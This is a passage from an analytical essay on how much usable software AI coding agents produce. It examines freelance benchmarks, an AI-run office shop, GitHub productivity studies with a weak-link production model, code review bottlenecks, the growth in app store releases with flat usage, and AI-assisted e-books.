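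Most of the agents' merged code is still there months later, and none of this evidence supports the view that agents mostly produce rubbish. But these were active projects whose maintainers had already filtered out much of the bad work, so the results depend on both the agents and the reviewers. They don't show how agents' code would fare if agents also decided what to merge.

### Work without a ready-made test

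A few experiments have given agents jobs for which nobody could write tests in advance. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and game development. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human judges compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

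This score was remarkably low, given that agents of the same period were completing coding tasks that took people hours. It was low partly because many of the projects needed drawings, models or video, which agents at the time could barely inspect. An agent can't correct a chair floating above the floor if it can't see the error. The index is therefore better evidence about freelance work as a whole than about software, and a score from October 2025 is a poor guide to the agents of December 2026. However, Epoch AI more recently tested models on its own work and none passed, which is consistent with the index's low score.

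Project Vend came closer to testing the product claim, because the agent had to please customers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. The shop lost money in the first month or so. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff easily talked it into discounts.

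A second phase, which Anthropic described that December, went much better. The shop mostly stopped losing money after the company brought in newer models, gave them better tools and made them follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic thought the procedures had made a large difference. But people had diagnosed the problems and designed the fixes, much as Carlini had done for the compiler. The customers were also mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, which made the job harder but customers much easier to find.

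AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. In spring 2025, the first group's goal was to raise money for charity. The agents chose the charities, set up a fundraising page and collected about $2,000 in a month. Later the agents organised an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

The agents achieved something, though not much for so many hours of work. It is hard to tell why people gave money or turned up. Many were already watching the experiment, and a story-reading in the park is more interesting if AI agents arranged it. Until agents can attract people who neither know nor care that an AI is involved, their users will usually have come because of the novelty.

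### What is still scarce in late 2026

Robinson (2026) reports in *Towards Self-Driving Codebases* that after a year in which many companies handed as much work as possible to agents, they had "mountains of dubious code, but no tsunami of incredible software", and human engineers still direct nearly all serious projects. Robinson's company sells tools for fixing this problem, which gives him a reason to describe it as large but solvable, though no obvious reason to understate what agents can do. He expects engineers' most valuable contribution to be good ideas, which depend on knowing a problem closely.

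Agents no longer make only copies of existing software. DoltHub, which makes the Dolt database, complained that agents seemed to produce little except copies in Rust. It then looked for ambitious, open-source programs that were new in some way and written almost entirely by agents. After two days it had found five, plus several from its own circle.

The top choice was CXDB, a program that stores agents' conversations and lets a user return to any point and branch off without copying what came before. StrongDM, the company that made it, has a rule that people neither write nor review the code. If the company keeps to it, CXDB had less human review than Bun or GitHub's port. But people still wrote the rule, decided what the product was for and published the product. Symphony, which OpenAI made to assign agents to items on a team's task list, is mainly a written specification, and an agent produced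 a working version from it in one attempt.

Researchers at Nvidia had agents build VibeTensor, a system that trains neural networks. They gave the agents high-level direction and relied on tests instead of reading each change. The agents wrote about 60,000 lines of code that could train real models, but the project also shows a risk of replacing review with tests. The researchers found that parts which were correct on their own could add up to a bad design, which they called the "Frankenstein Effect". They advise against using the system in production.

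The best candidates for lasting use come from people who worked closely with their agents. The programmer Steve Yegge made Beads, a tool that helps agents remember unfinished tasks, and says he has never read its code. Anthropic credited Beads as an inspiration for a feature of Claude Code. The person who wrote DoltHub's list made DoltLite, a small database that keeps a history of every change. He estimates that it would have taken at least three years by hand, and agents produced it in three months. But customers had been asking for something like it since 2019, and he still spends six to eight hours a day on it.

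These programs are good evidence for the task claim, and for the view that a skilled person with agents can make something new. They don't yet support the product claim, because a person had the idea in every case where the record is clear. Nearly all of them are also tools for programmers or other agents. Their makers were typical users, so they could judge the tools themselves and reach similar users without much marketing, whereas an agent building software for small restaurants would have neither advantage.

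A short search may have missed a better example. DoltHub relied on what maintainers disclosed, considered only open-source projects, and believes some developers hide their use of agents because they fear ridicule. But a company whose agent had thought of a product, built it and found paying customers by itself would have a strong reason to announce it. AI companies already publicise lesser results, such as a compiler that nobody uses and a shop that sells snacks to their own staff, so they would be unlikely to keep such a success quiet for long.

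## Where gains are lost between writing code and releasing software

Much faster coding may produce only a little more software if people still take as long as before to choose what to build, judge the result and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated how much of the gain remains after each step from a line of code to a release. Theirs is the only study that follows so many developers through so many steps, but its estimates for releases are less reliable than its other estimates.

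### How the study compares developers

People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so comparing adopters with everyone else would make almost any tool look good. To avoid this, the economists matched each adopter with a developer who was active on the same date or in the same week one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They might pair someone who first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. Using developers from a year earlier kept undetected users of the new tools out of the comparison group.

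The economists used the traces that agents leave in public projects to find out when people adopted each tool. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also gave them confidential records of who used its Copilot tools and when.

They divided each developer's weekly output by their own average before adoption, then subtracted the same figure for the matched developer. The result is an average of individual percentage gains. They used weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people experiment heavily at first. Commits by adopters of interactive agents rose by 259% in the first week, then settled at a gain of 109%.

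As a check, the economists ran the same comparison for GitHub Pro and Docker, two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. If people also seemed to become more productive when they started using these products, some of the apparent effect of AI might only reflect a busy period.

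| Change in weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker | GitHub Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% | +179% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% | +26% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% | +14% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% | −23% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +12% | +8% |

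The gains from AI shrink at almost every step between writing code and releasing software. Autocomplete users changed more than three times as many lines of code but had only 10% more releases. Interactive agents had larger effects at every step, but their users had only 20% more releases after changing 741% more lines.

The column for autonomous agents includes only the agents' own output, measured relative to the developer's earlier output. These agents deliver their work as pull requests, so their gain in pull requests is about twice their gain in commits, a pattern not seen with other tools. They don't publish releases, so the study has no release estimate for them.

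Demirer and colleagues summarise these results as 180% more commits and 30% more releases. They get these totals by adding up columns that describe different groups of people, some of them three years apart, and nobody in the study was observed making a 180% gain. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the loss between commits and releases, because autonomous agents add 34 percentage points to the commit total but have no separate figure in the release total. Without them, the totals would be about 145% and 30%.

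GitHub's overall totals, which involve no matching, fit the same pattern. From early 2025, merged pull requests and new public projects both rose above their earlier trends, and pull requests rose further above their trend than new projects did.

### Why faster coding adds so few releases

When every part of a job has to go well, improving one part does little for the whole. Economists call this a weak-link problem. Michael Kremer described it in 1993 in his "O-ring" theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones has since applied the idea to AI.

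Demirer and colleagues built a model of software production in which code passes through six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first requires both the previous stage's output and further work, such as testing, reviewing or deciding which changes belong together. The team behind the recipe app needs finished features and someone to test them together to make a release. Doubling the features won't double the number of good releases if the tester works the same hours.

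Two parameters determine how much of a gain in writing code carries through to released software. θ (theta) measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage before it. With θ = 0.75, a 1% increase in the previous stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. When σ is below 1, code and human work are complements, so extra code is worth little if no one reviews it.

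If output at one stage grows by a factor A and human work at the next stage doesn't change, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The economists chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 because these values came closest to reproducing the effects of autocomplete. They used autocomplete because it helps only with typing code, so any gain at a later stage must have come up from the first. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. A 228% gain in lines means that A = 3.28, so the number of files grows by a factor of

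[0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

which is a gain of 54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as the new A gives 1.30 for commits, and repeating this three more times leads to releases.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Model, 228% more code | Model, unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% |
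| Releases | +10% | +9.1% | +9.5% |

The last column shows what would happen if AI could write an unlimited amount of code. A⁻³ would fall to zero, but releases would rise by only about 9%, because the human share of each stage would still limit them. The formula gives a rise of 8.1% for a tool that doubled the amount of code.

No realistic study could distinguish doubling the code from having unlimited code. Their predicted effects on releases differ by only about 1.4 percentage points, while the standard error of the measured effect is 4.1 points. The measured 10% is only about 1.1 times as likely with unlimited code as with twice as much. If the model is right, we can learn almost nothing about how good AI is at writing code from release counts, so a small rise in releases doesn't show that agents write code either well or badly.

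### Whether there is really a ceiling

The study provides good evidence that gains shrink, but much weaker evidence for a 9% ceiling, because the ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ unchanged, unlimited code would raise releases by 31% if σ were 0.5 and by 125% if it were 0.75. If σ were 1 or above, there would be no ceiling.

Most of the evidence for a low σ comes from the first step, where a 228% gain in lines becomes a 51% gain in files. But lines are the least reliable measure of work in the study. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, some of the apparent loss at this step comes from padding. The economists reply that autocomplete users approve every suggestion, but people can easily approve a suggestion that is longer than necessary.

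The ceiling looks doubtful if the calculation leaves out lines of code and starts from files. Without a ceiling (σ = 1 and θ = 0.65), the formula predicts gains of 31%, 19%, 12% and 8% for the other four stages. With the published values, it predicts 29%, 18%, 13% and 9%. Both versions fit the measured effects about equally well, but if developers produced ten times as many files, releases would rise by 51% in the version without a ceiling and by 14% in the published one. Autocomplete never had an effect that large, so its results can't show which version is right.

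A reviewer on the muratbuffalo blog reached a different ceiling from the same study. The reviewer doubted that software moves through neat stages and used Amdahl's law instead, a rule from computing. If a share P of a job becomes S times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − P) + P/S)

times as fast. Comparing the gains in commits and releases gives a P of about 35% for all three generations of tools, so even instant coding would raise releases by only about 53%. The reviewer thought 35% was plausible because developers typically spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code.

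The ceilings of 9% and 53% differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about how developers use the time that AI saves. Suppose a developer spends 14 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 26 hours on everything else. If writing code took no time and she moved those 14 hours to her other work, she could finish 40/26, or 1.54, times as much. The 9% ceiling assumes that work at the later stages doesn't increase. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that people will shift their time, but say they left this out because it makes the model too hard to solve.

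Over several years, companies can also move staff into testing and review, so about 53% is a more sensible guess than 9% for a tool that only writes code, though agents already do more than that.

### Signs that agents help at later stages

Interactive agents increased releases by more than the model allows for any increase in code. Given their 741% gain in lines of code, the formula predicts about 58% more files, 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests, or roughly a third of the measured gains. It predicts 9% more releases, while the study found 20%.

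The economists attribute this to agents also helping with later work. An agent can edit many files together, describe the changes for a reviewer and point out the parts that need attention. A gain that begins at a later stage shrinks less before release. Carrying the measured 65% gain in pull requests through the two remaining stages gives 21% more releases, almost exactly the measured figure. This suggests that the agents helped a great deal with work up to the pull request but very little after it. Unlimited pull requests would have raised releases by 32% if the last two stages hadn't changed.

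Some of the improvement may have come from differences between the users rather than the tools. Before adoption, autocomplete users averaged about 18 commits a week and agent users about six. Less active developers made larger percentage gains with every tool, so agents would have looked better than autocomplete even if the two had been equally useful.

Better models probably mattered too. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits was fairly steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The first autocomplete users, whose underlying model hadn't changed, saw no such rise. This evidence is useful because it follows the same people over time, although the Claude Code users also had nine months of practice by the time Opus 4.5 came out.

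### Problems with the release estimates

The comparison with Docker raises a problem for the study, because the gains of people who started using Docker shrank in much the same way as those of autocomplete users, from 183% for lines to 12% for releases. Docker users also gained more than autocomplete users in files and pull requests, and slightly more in releases. The economists are right that agents had much larger effects than Docker at most stages, but they fitted their model to autocomplete. Part of the pattern they fitted may appear whenever a developer starts something new.

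Subtracting Docker's gains from those of interactive agents leaves gains of 86% in commits, 43% in pull requests and 22% in projects, so the evidence that gains shrink from commits to projects is convincing. The remaining gain in releases is only 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3% to 18%.

This is a harsh test, because Docker helps people package software and may well lead to more releases. Many people who started using it in 2025 were probably starting to use AI too. GitHub Pro is a cleaner comparison because its users subscribed in 2022, but only 273 of them had published releases beforehand. Their 8% gain has a standard error of 15 points, so it is almost no help as a comparison.

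Results also vary a lot by tool. Releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users but barely changed for users of GitHub's interactive agent or Codex. Either the tools or the people using them differed greatly in 2025.

The study's way of counting releases can also miss gains or overstate them. Each week, it takes the projects a developer has worked on in the past 12 weeks and counts how many published at least one release. A version with 24 new features counts the same as one with 12, so if the recipe team kept to its usual schedule and put twice as much into each version, the study would find no gain. The count can rise too easily because a developer who makes one small change to a busy project gets credit for its releases for the next 12 weeks. Agent users worked on 26% more projects, which could account for much of their 20% gain in releases.

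The release figures also exclude anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adopting an agent, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined. Only about 12% of the agent users in the commit analysis remained. The figures therefore miss people who used an agent to publish their first project, which may be one of the most important things agents make possible.

Even among those who remained, results varied widely around the average. Releases rose by 59% in the least active tenth of developers and fell by 0.7% in the most active tenth. Since active developers publish far more releases, the total number probably rose by much less than 20%. The near-zero change among the most active developers may partly come from the counting method, though, because a project that already publishes something every week can't score any higher.

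The data leave out private projects and are getting old. The figures for weeks 21 to 30 come from people who had adopted an agent by early September 2025, and the analysis ends in early February 2026.

Microsoft's involvement is a smaller worry. It sells Copilot, and outsiders can't check the confidential records it supplied. But two of the study's findings are unfavorable to Microsoft. A competitor's product had larger effects than Microsoft's own, and most of the gain disappeared before release.

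There is strong evidence that agents raised coding activity much more than the number of projects people worked on. The effect on releases was probably positive but could have been close to zero, and nobody knows how much more went into each release.

### Review inside companies

Studies of companies examine one likely bottleneck more closely, the review of pull requests. The most detailed, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited access to AI tools, so this was close to a best case.

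Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer at the company rose from 21 to 44. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company coped mainly by having people do less of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% afterwards.

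Even after the researchers adjusted for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) describes much longer delays. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used data on 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The typical time in review rose more than fivefold, and the wait for a first review rose by 157%, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*. Merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16%. The tenth of teams with suitable records released new versions about 12% less often.

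The two estimates of delay measure different things. If a queue slows every pull request in a given month, He and colleagues' comparison doesn't capture that delay, but Faros's figure includes it. Faros's figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed as teams adopted AI, because it has no comparison group.

There are other reasons to treat the Faros numbers cautiously. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use. Its previous report found a 98% increase in merges and a 91% increase in review time, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). The two reports cover different teams, so they don't show a trend, but the large difference between them suggests neither result is typical. In the newer report, developers also completed 66% more large features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that review absorbs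 nearly all the gains.

Code review takes up the author's time as well as the reviewer's. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites a Google finding that authors spend about 60 minutes of active work on an average change after sending it for review. Suppose the change also takes four hours to write. If an agent makes the writing ten times as fast, the author's total time falls from five hours to 84 minutes, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Even if the writing took no time, the speed-up would be only five times.

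A developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) could produce five pull requests a day, but then had to answer comments on all of them and keep restarting the automated builds. Others said that managers expected AI's speed without allowing for review.

Experienced developers may do most of the extra review work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) reports that after Copilot's launch, core contributors to open-source projects wrote less code relative to other contributors, and reviewed more. A project could therefore receive more code while its most capable developers had less time to write their own.

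It isn't clear how much harm companies do when they cut back on human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little of importance, or perhaps AI reviewers caught the same mistakes. But counting undone changes is a crude measure that can miss failures in use and problems that build up slowly. Faros found 54% more bugs per developer, though its comparison is weaker.

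### Whether a human bottleneck is a limit of capability

People who defend agents often argue that the agents are good enough but the people around them are too slow. This is a fair defence of the claim that agents can complete specified tasks, since an agent may complete a task perfectly and the work may then wait a week for someone to look at it.

This argument is a much weaker defence of the product claim. To turn an open-ended goal into a good product, an agent has to test its work, notice what is wrong and decide when to stop. If a person does those jobs because the agent does them badly, the bottleneck is a limit of the agent. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer similarly says that some bottlenecks are technical or mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

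The two are connected in the economists' own model. When AI does the work at some stage, output depends on how much of it a person can check in an hour, which is the model's measure of the AI's quality. Suppose a reviewer can safely approve 200 lines an hour from today's agent. If she could approve 2,000 from a more reliable one, she might stop being a bottleneck without working any faster. If the code needed no checking, the stage would be fully automated.

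Some bottlenecks would remain no matter how good the agents became. A bank may require a named person to approve every change, and a company may release monthly because its customers dislike frequent updates. A reviewer also has to keep checking a reliable agent until she has reason to trust it. Using another model as the reviewer only partly solves this problem because, as Bhati points out, there may then be little independent evidence that the code is right.

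Studying developers who don't need anyone's approval is the best way to separate these explanations. Only about two-fifths of the agent users in Demirer and colleagues' commit analysis had opened a pull request in the weeks before adoption, so many of them probably worked without formal review. Slow review by colleagues is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss. Someone working alone still has to think of something worth making and find out whether it works for other people, and both tasks depend mostly on judgement rather than coding speed.

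Companies that have dropped human review, such as StrongDM, offer a stronger test of whether review is the main constraint. If it is, they should soon be releasing far more useful software than similar companies that check every change. If they aren't, it is more likely that agents still can't do much of what reviewers and product managers do.

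## Whether the new software finds users

Many app makers work alone and publish through a store, so they don't have to wait for colleagues. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had never made a mobile app before he built a news reader last winter with AI tools. The Star's *'Vibecoded' apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) reports that the app took him about seven weeks, was downloaded 1,300 times and earned about $500 in profit. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week. Within about two months, it had 20,000 downloads and had made him about $3,000.

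Pérez has done better than most. AI tools have greatly increased the number of new apps, but total use of new apps has barely changed.

### How many new apps there are

Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (which offers add-ons for Google's browser) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. For the two phone stores, they used weekly snapshots of the whole catalogue and dated each app from its first appearance. Stores keep removing apps, so counting only those still available would miss many older ones and exaggerate the growth.

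| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, latest |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| SourceForge | – | No acceleration |

Apple's store provides the clearest evidence that agents made a difference. The increase began in 2025, around when Judge's charts ended, and became steeper in 2026. Google Play's monthly total had fallen from over 120,000 in mid-2020, partly because Google made its rules stricter. Some of the recovery may be due to developers adjusting to those rules. Growth in Chrome extensions picked up in 2024, before agents were common. The economists suggest that autocomplete may have been enough to help with such simple programs. They attribute SourceForge's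 flat numbers to its developers using less AI, though people may also prefer to publish new projects elsewhere.

Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app-market figures, reports a similar rise for Apple. According to The Star, its estimate of new iOS apps per year peaked at about 890,000 in 2016, fell to about 420,000 in 2022 and recovered to about 600,000 in 2025. The estimate for the first half of 2026 alone is about 560,000. The Information reports a Sensor Tower figure of 235,800 for the first quarter, which leaves an average of about 108,000 a month for the second, close to the economists' estimate for April.

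Developers published about 74,000 apps a month in 2016 without agents, so the number of new apps alone doesn't prove that AI can do anything people couldn't. Developers rushed in then because a simple game could earn its maker a fortune. Downloads are now growing by only 2% or 3% a year, which gives developers much less reason to expect a fortune, so the most likely cause of the new boom is cheaper development.

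### Why the counts disagree

Published growth rates for new iOS apps range from 24% to 100%, mostly because they cover different periods and growth was speeding up. Sensor Tower's figures show growth of 30% for 2025, 84% for the first quarter of 2026 and about 100% for the first half.

Some of the disagreement is real. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* puts growth in 2025 at 24%, citing data from Sensor Tower and the bank Wells Fargo. For early 2026, MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* gives an estimate of 60% from Appfigures, another analytics firm, compared with Sensor Tower's 84%. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* says Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it can collect.

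People also describe the same numbers differently. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* treats new apps and "submissions" as the same thing, although Apple reviews submissions and doesn't approve them all. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), which relays a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, says that Demirer and colleagues found 120,000 new iOS apps a month, but the economists' own figure is about 100,000. The exact size of the boom is uncertain, but all these sources report that it is large.

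### How little people use the new apps

The economists added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted installations for Android and Chrome, and ratings for iOS because Apple doesn't publish download figures. The iOS and Android totals stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. They would have risen with the number of apps if the additional apps had been as popular as earlier ones. The Chrome total fell quickly, but it had been falling before agents arrived.

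Most new iOS apps already found few users in January 2025, when about 79% had fewer than ten ratings after three months. That share then rose to about 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%, while the share of Android apps with fewer than 100 downloads rose less.

These shares give a rough idea of how the additional apps performed. For every 100 iOS apps released in a month at the start of 2025, about 21 reached ten ratings. A year later, 160 to 184 apps were released for every 100 earlier, depending on which growth estimate is right. If 14% of them reached ten ratings, that is 22 to 26 apps. So releases rose by 60 to 84 apps, but the number with even this small an audience rose by only one to five. If the other 100 apps did as well as before, 2% to 6% of the additional ones reached ten ratings, compared with 21% previously.

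Ratings are a crude measure of use because most people never leave one and first-time developers may not think to ask for them. But the Android and Chrome figures don't depend on ratings, and they also show more apps with tiny audiences.

Timing is a bigger limitation. The data end in May 2026, so apps released after February don't have a full three months of use. The economists' results therefore leave out apps from the months with the most releases, and everything people have built with the stronger models released since. The comparison of 2024 with 2025 also covers a year in which the number of new apps rose by only about 30%. A 30% increase in use should probably have been visible, but much less obvious than a doubling.

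Newer figures combine new and well-established apps, so they can't show how the newest ones are doing. Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads grew by 3% to 35.4 billion in 2025 and by 2% to 17.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Huxiu reports that by August 2026, Americans were spending 7% more time in apps than in December 2024, but only 2% more money. These totals show no sign of a surge in use that began after the economists' data ended.

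### What could keep use flat

The simplest explanation is that many of the new apps are bad. TechSpot describes complaints about clones of well-known apps and reports of programs that don't work as advertised. Even if the tools produce decent code, easier development encourages people to publish ideas that nobody would previously have spent months on. If poor quality is the main problem, people who try the new apps should delete them quickly or give them low ratings, while good new apps should find users about as easily as before.

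Alternatively, the apps may be as good as ever, but people can't notice twice as many of them because search results and recommendations have limited space. In that case, each new app should get less use on average while the total stays the same, which is roughly what happened on iOS and Android. MacStories, which reviews apps, says discovery has gone "from bad to worse". It also says new developers now often get in touch after release instead of before, and that their apps rarely have reviews. The lack of reviews could mean that nobody has found the apps yet, or that people found them and didn't care.

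The economists say that their data can't separate poor quality from limited attention. One way to separate them would be to follow developers who had several successful apps before 2025. Their new apps should also be getting fewer early users if attention is the problem, but should be doing as well as before if quality is. The economists' data already include each app's developer and, for the phone stores, the app's average score, so this comparison wouldn't require new data.

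Good apps may also take longer than three months to spread. The economists found similar results with other time windows, but even the earliest agent-built apps had been out for little more than a year when the data ended. If slow discovery is the explanation, apps released in 2025 should eventually overtake those released in 2024 when both are measured at the same age. So far, store-wide downloads have grown weakly and show no sign of this, but downloads of established apps could easily hide it.

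People may already have all the apps they want. The Star notes that users had settled on a handful of apps long before agents arrived, and that growth in the App Store stalled after 2017. This may explain why total downloads barely grow, but it can't fully explain why new apps get no more use, because people could switch from older apps to clearly better new ones without spending more time on their phones.

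The success of AI assistants also shows that people will still adopt a new app when they want it enough. *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* reports that downloads of AI apps doubled in 2025 to over 3.8 billion, with ChatGPT the most downloaded. Those apps had enormous publicity, so their success is stronger evidence against the idea that demand for new apps is saturated than against the idea that people's limited attention keeps new apps from finding users.

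AI assistants may be one reason new apps struggle to find users. Someone who can ask ChatGPT to plan a week of meals has less need for a meal-planning app. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, based on surveys of American adults, estimates that the value users get from generative AI rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year between July 2025 and March 2026. Huxiu reports that US revenue from productivity apps, a category that includes the assistants, roughly doubled while total app revenue rose by only 2%. If both figures cover the same period, revenue from all other apps must have fallen, unless productivity apps started with less than about 2% of total revenue.

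If assistants are replacing small apps, new writing and planning tools should be struggling more than new games or camera apps. Appfigures found that productivity and utility apps were among the categories moving up the rankings for new releases in early 2026, so many new developers may be building things that an assistant already does. But games, which assistants don't obviously replace, also lost revenue in the US, so this explanation probably covers only part of the market.

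The explanations are compatible. Given the figures, saturated demand is unlikely to be the full explanation, but the figures aren't enough to determine how much of the problem comes from bad apps and how much from good apps that nobody notices.

### Whether the new apps suit people better

New apps could benefit people without increasing total use. A runner might switch from a general fitness app to one designed for trail running, spend the same amount of time on it and be happier. Demirer and colleagues concluded that their evidence "ruled out" this possibility. They reasoned that if people were switching to apps that suited them better, a larger share of new apps should have reached a modest audience, but the share that failed to reach one had risen.

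This argument doesn't work, because people benefit from the number of good apps, and the economists tested the share. A store that adds ten excellent apps and 1,000 useless ones has a much lower share of good apps, but its customers have ten more to choose from. By the rough calculation above, the number of iOS apps reaching ten ratings rose by between 7% and 23% even as the share fell. Rounding could account for the lower figure, so the increase may not be real, but nothing here shows that the number fell.

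A test based on ten ratings can also miss apps that suit a few people very well. An app for a single choir might have 40 devoted users and no ratings.

The economists also say that flat total use rules out a benefit from many niche apps with small audiences. It does rule out a large benefit, but a small one could go undetected. Suppose a month's new iOS apps normally collect a million ratings between them (an invented round number), and 2,000 additional apps get 20 ratings each. They would add 40,000 ratings, or 4%, which ordinary variation from month to month could hide.

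The paper's introduction is more careful and concludes only that the evidence doesn't "strongly support" better matching, which is fair. The gains are probably small so far, because few of the additional apps have received even ten ratings.

### What happened with books

AI has also led to many more books being published, and readers do seem to have benefited a little. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) studies e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. It estimates each book's readership from its number of ratings, adjusted for the book's age.

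The average new book became less popular. But among each month's releases in a category, roughly the first thousand books below the top 100 were more popular than books at the same ranks had been before. The top 100 were about as popular as before.

This can happen whenever the number of products grows fast enough. Suppose the quality of books follows a bell curve, and a category goes from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000. The 200th-best book then ranks above 93% of the others instead of 80%. Those positions are 0.66 standard deviations apart, so the 200th-best book improves unless average quality falls by more than that. For the tenth-best book, the gap is only 0.39. A fall of half a standard deviation would therefore make the tenth-best book worse and the 200th-best book better.

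Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the overall benefit with a model of how readers choose between books. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), an NBER summary, reports that readers would have been 13% worse off if the number of books had stayed the same while quality fell. Readers were instead about 5% better off because the number of new books rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25.

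The estimates have become less impressive as the work has progressed. The January version suggested that AI could eventually raise the benefit readers get from books by a quarter to a half. A May revision looked for AI-written text in more than 50,000 randomly chosen books, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). In it, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books had made readers 7% better off in 2025, though this isn't directly comparable with the January figure, which was a long-run projection. In the latest revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they describe the gain as only modest.

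Demirer and colleagues contrast the books with apps, where they see no benefit from niche products. But they measured total use after three months, while Reimers and Waldfogel compared products at the same rank, and many of the books had been out for a year or more. Nobody has published the same comparison for apps. A benefit as small as the one for books could easily exist in the app stores without showing up in total use that early.

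There are also reasons to expect a smaller benefit from apps. Someone with a good alarm clock app may not look for another for years, unlike a reader who enjoys a detective story and soon wants a new one. Apps also need updates when phones change, and a person who made one in a weekend may not bother.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that most of the gap in readership between AI books and other books arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. The gap also narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025. Many new app developers are beginners, so their apps' lack of users may similarly reflect their inexperience as much as the limits of the agents.

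### What flat use says about capability

The app boom is good evidence that AI tools can help people turn an idea into a small program that runs and passes an app store's review. Many of these people couldn't have done it before, or wouldn't have spent the time. Download numbers make little difference to this claim.

Flat use is stronger evidence against the claim that agents have made it much easier to create software people want. If they had, more of the additional apps should have found at least a small audience, even in a crowded store. But this evidence isn't decisive, because a good app by an unknown developer can go unnoticed.

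App store results are a much weaker test of whether agents can develop a successful product on their own. Pérez chose both ideas himself, and the app that took him a week attracted about 15 times as many downloads as the one that took seven weeks. Most of the unsuccessful apps probably also began with a person's idea, so their failure is as much evidence about people's judgement of what others want as about the agents that wrote the code.

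## Measured and reported speed-ups, in trials and inside AI companies

App stores and public code show what people made with agents, but not how long it took. The best-known attempt to measure this directly is the METR trial that prompted Judge to time his own work.

### The early-2025 trial

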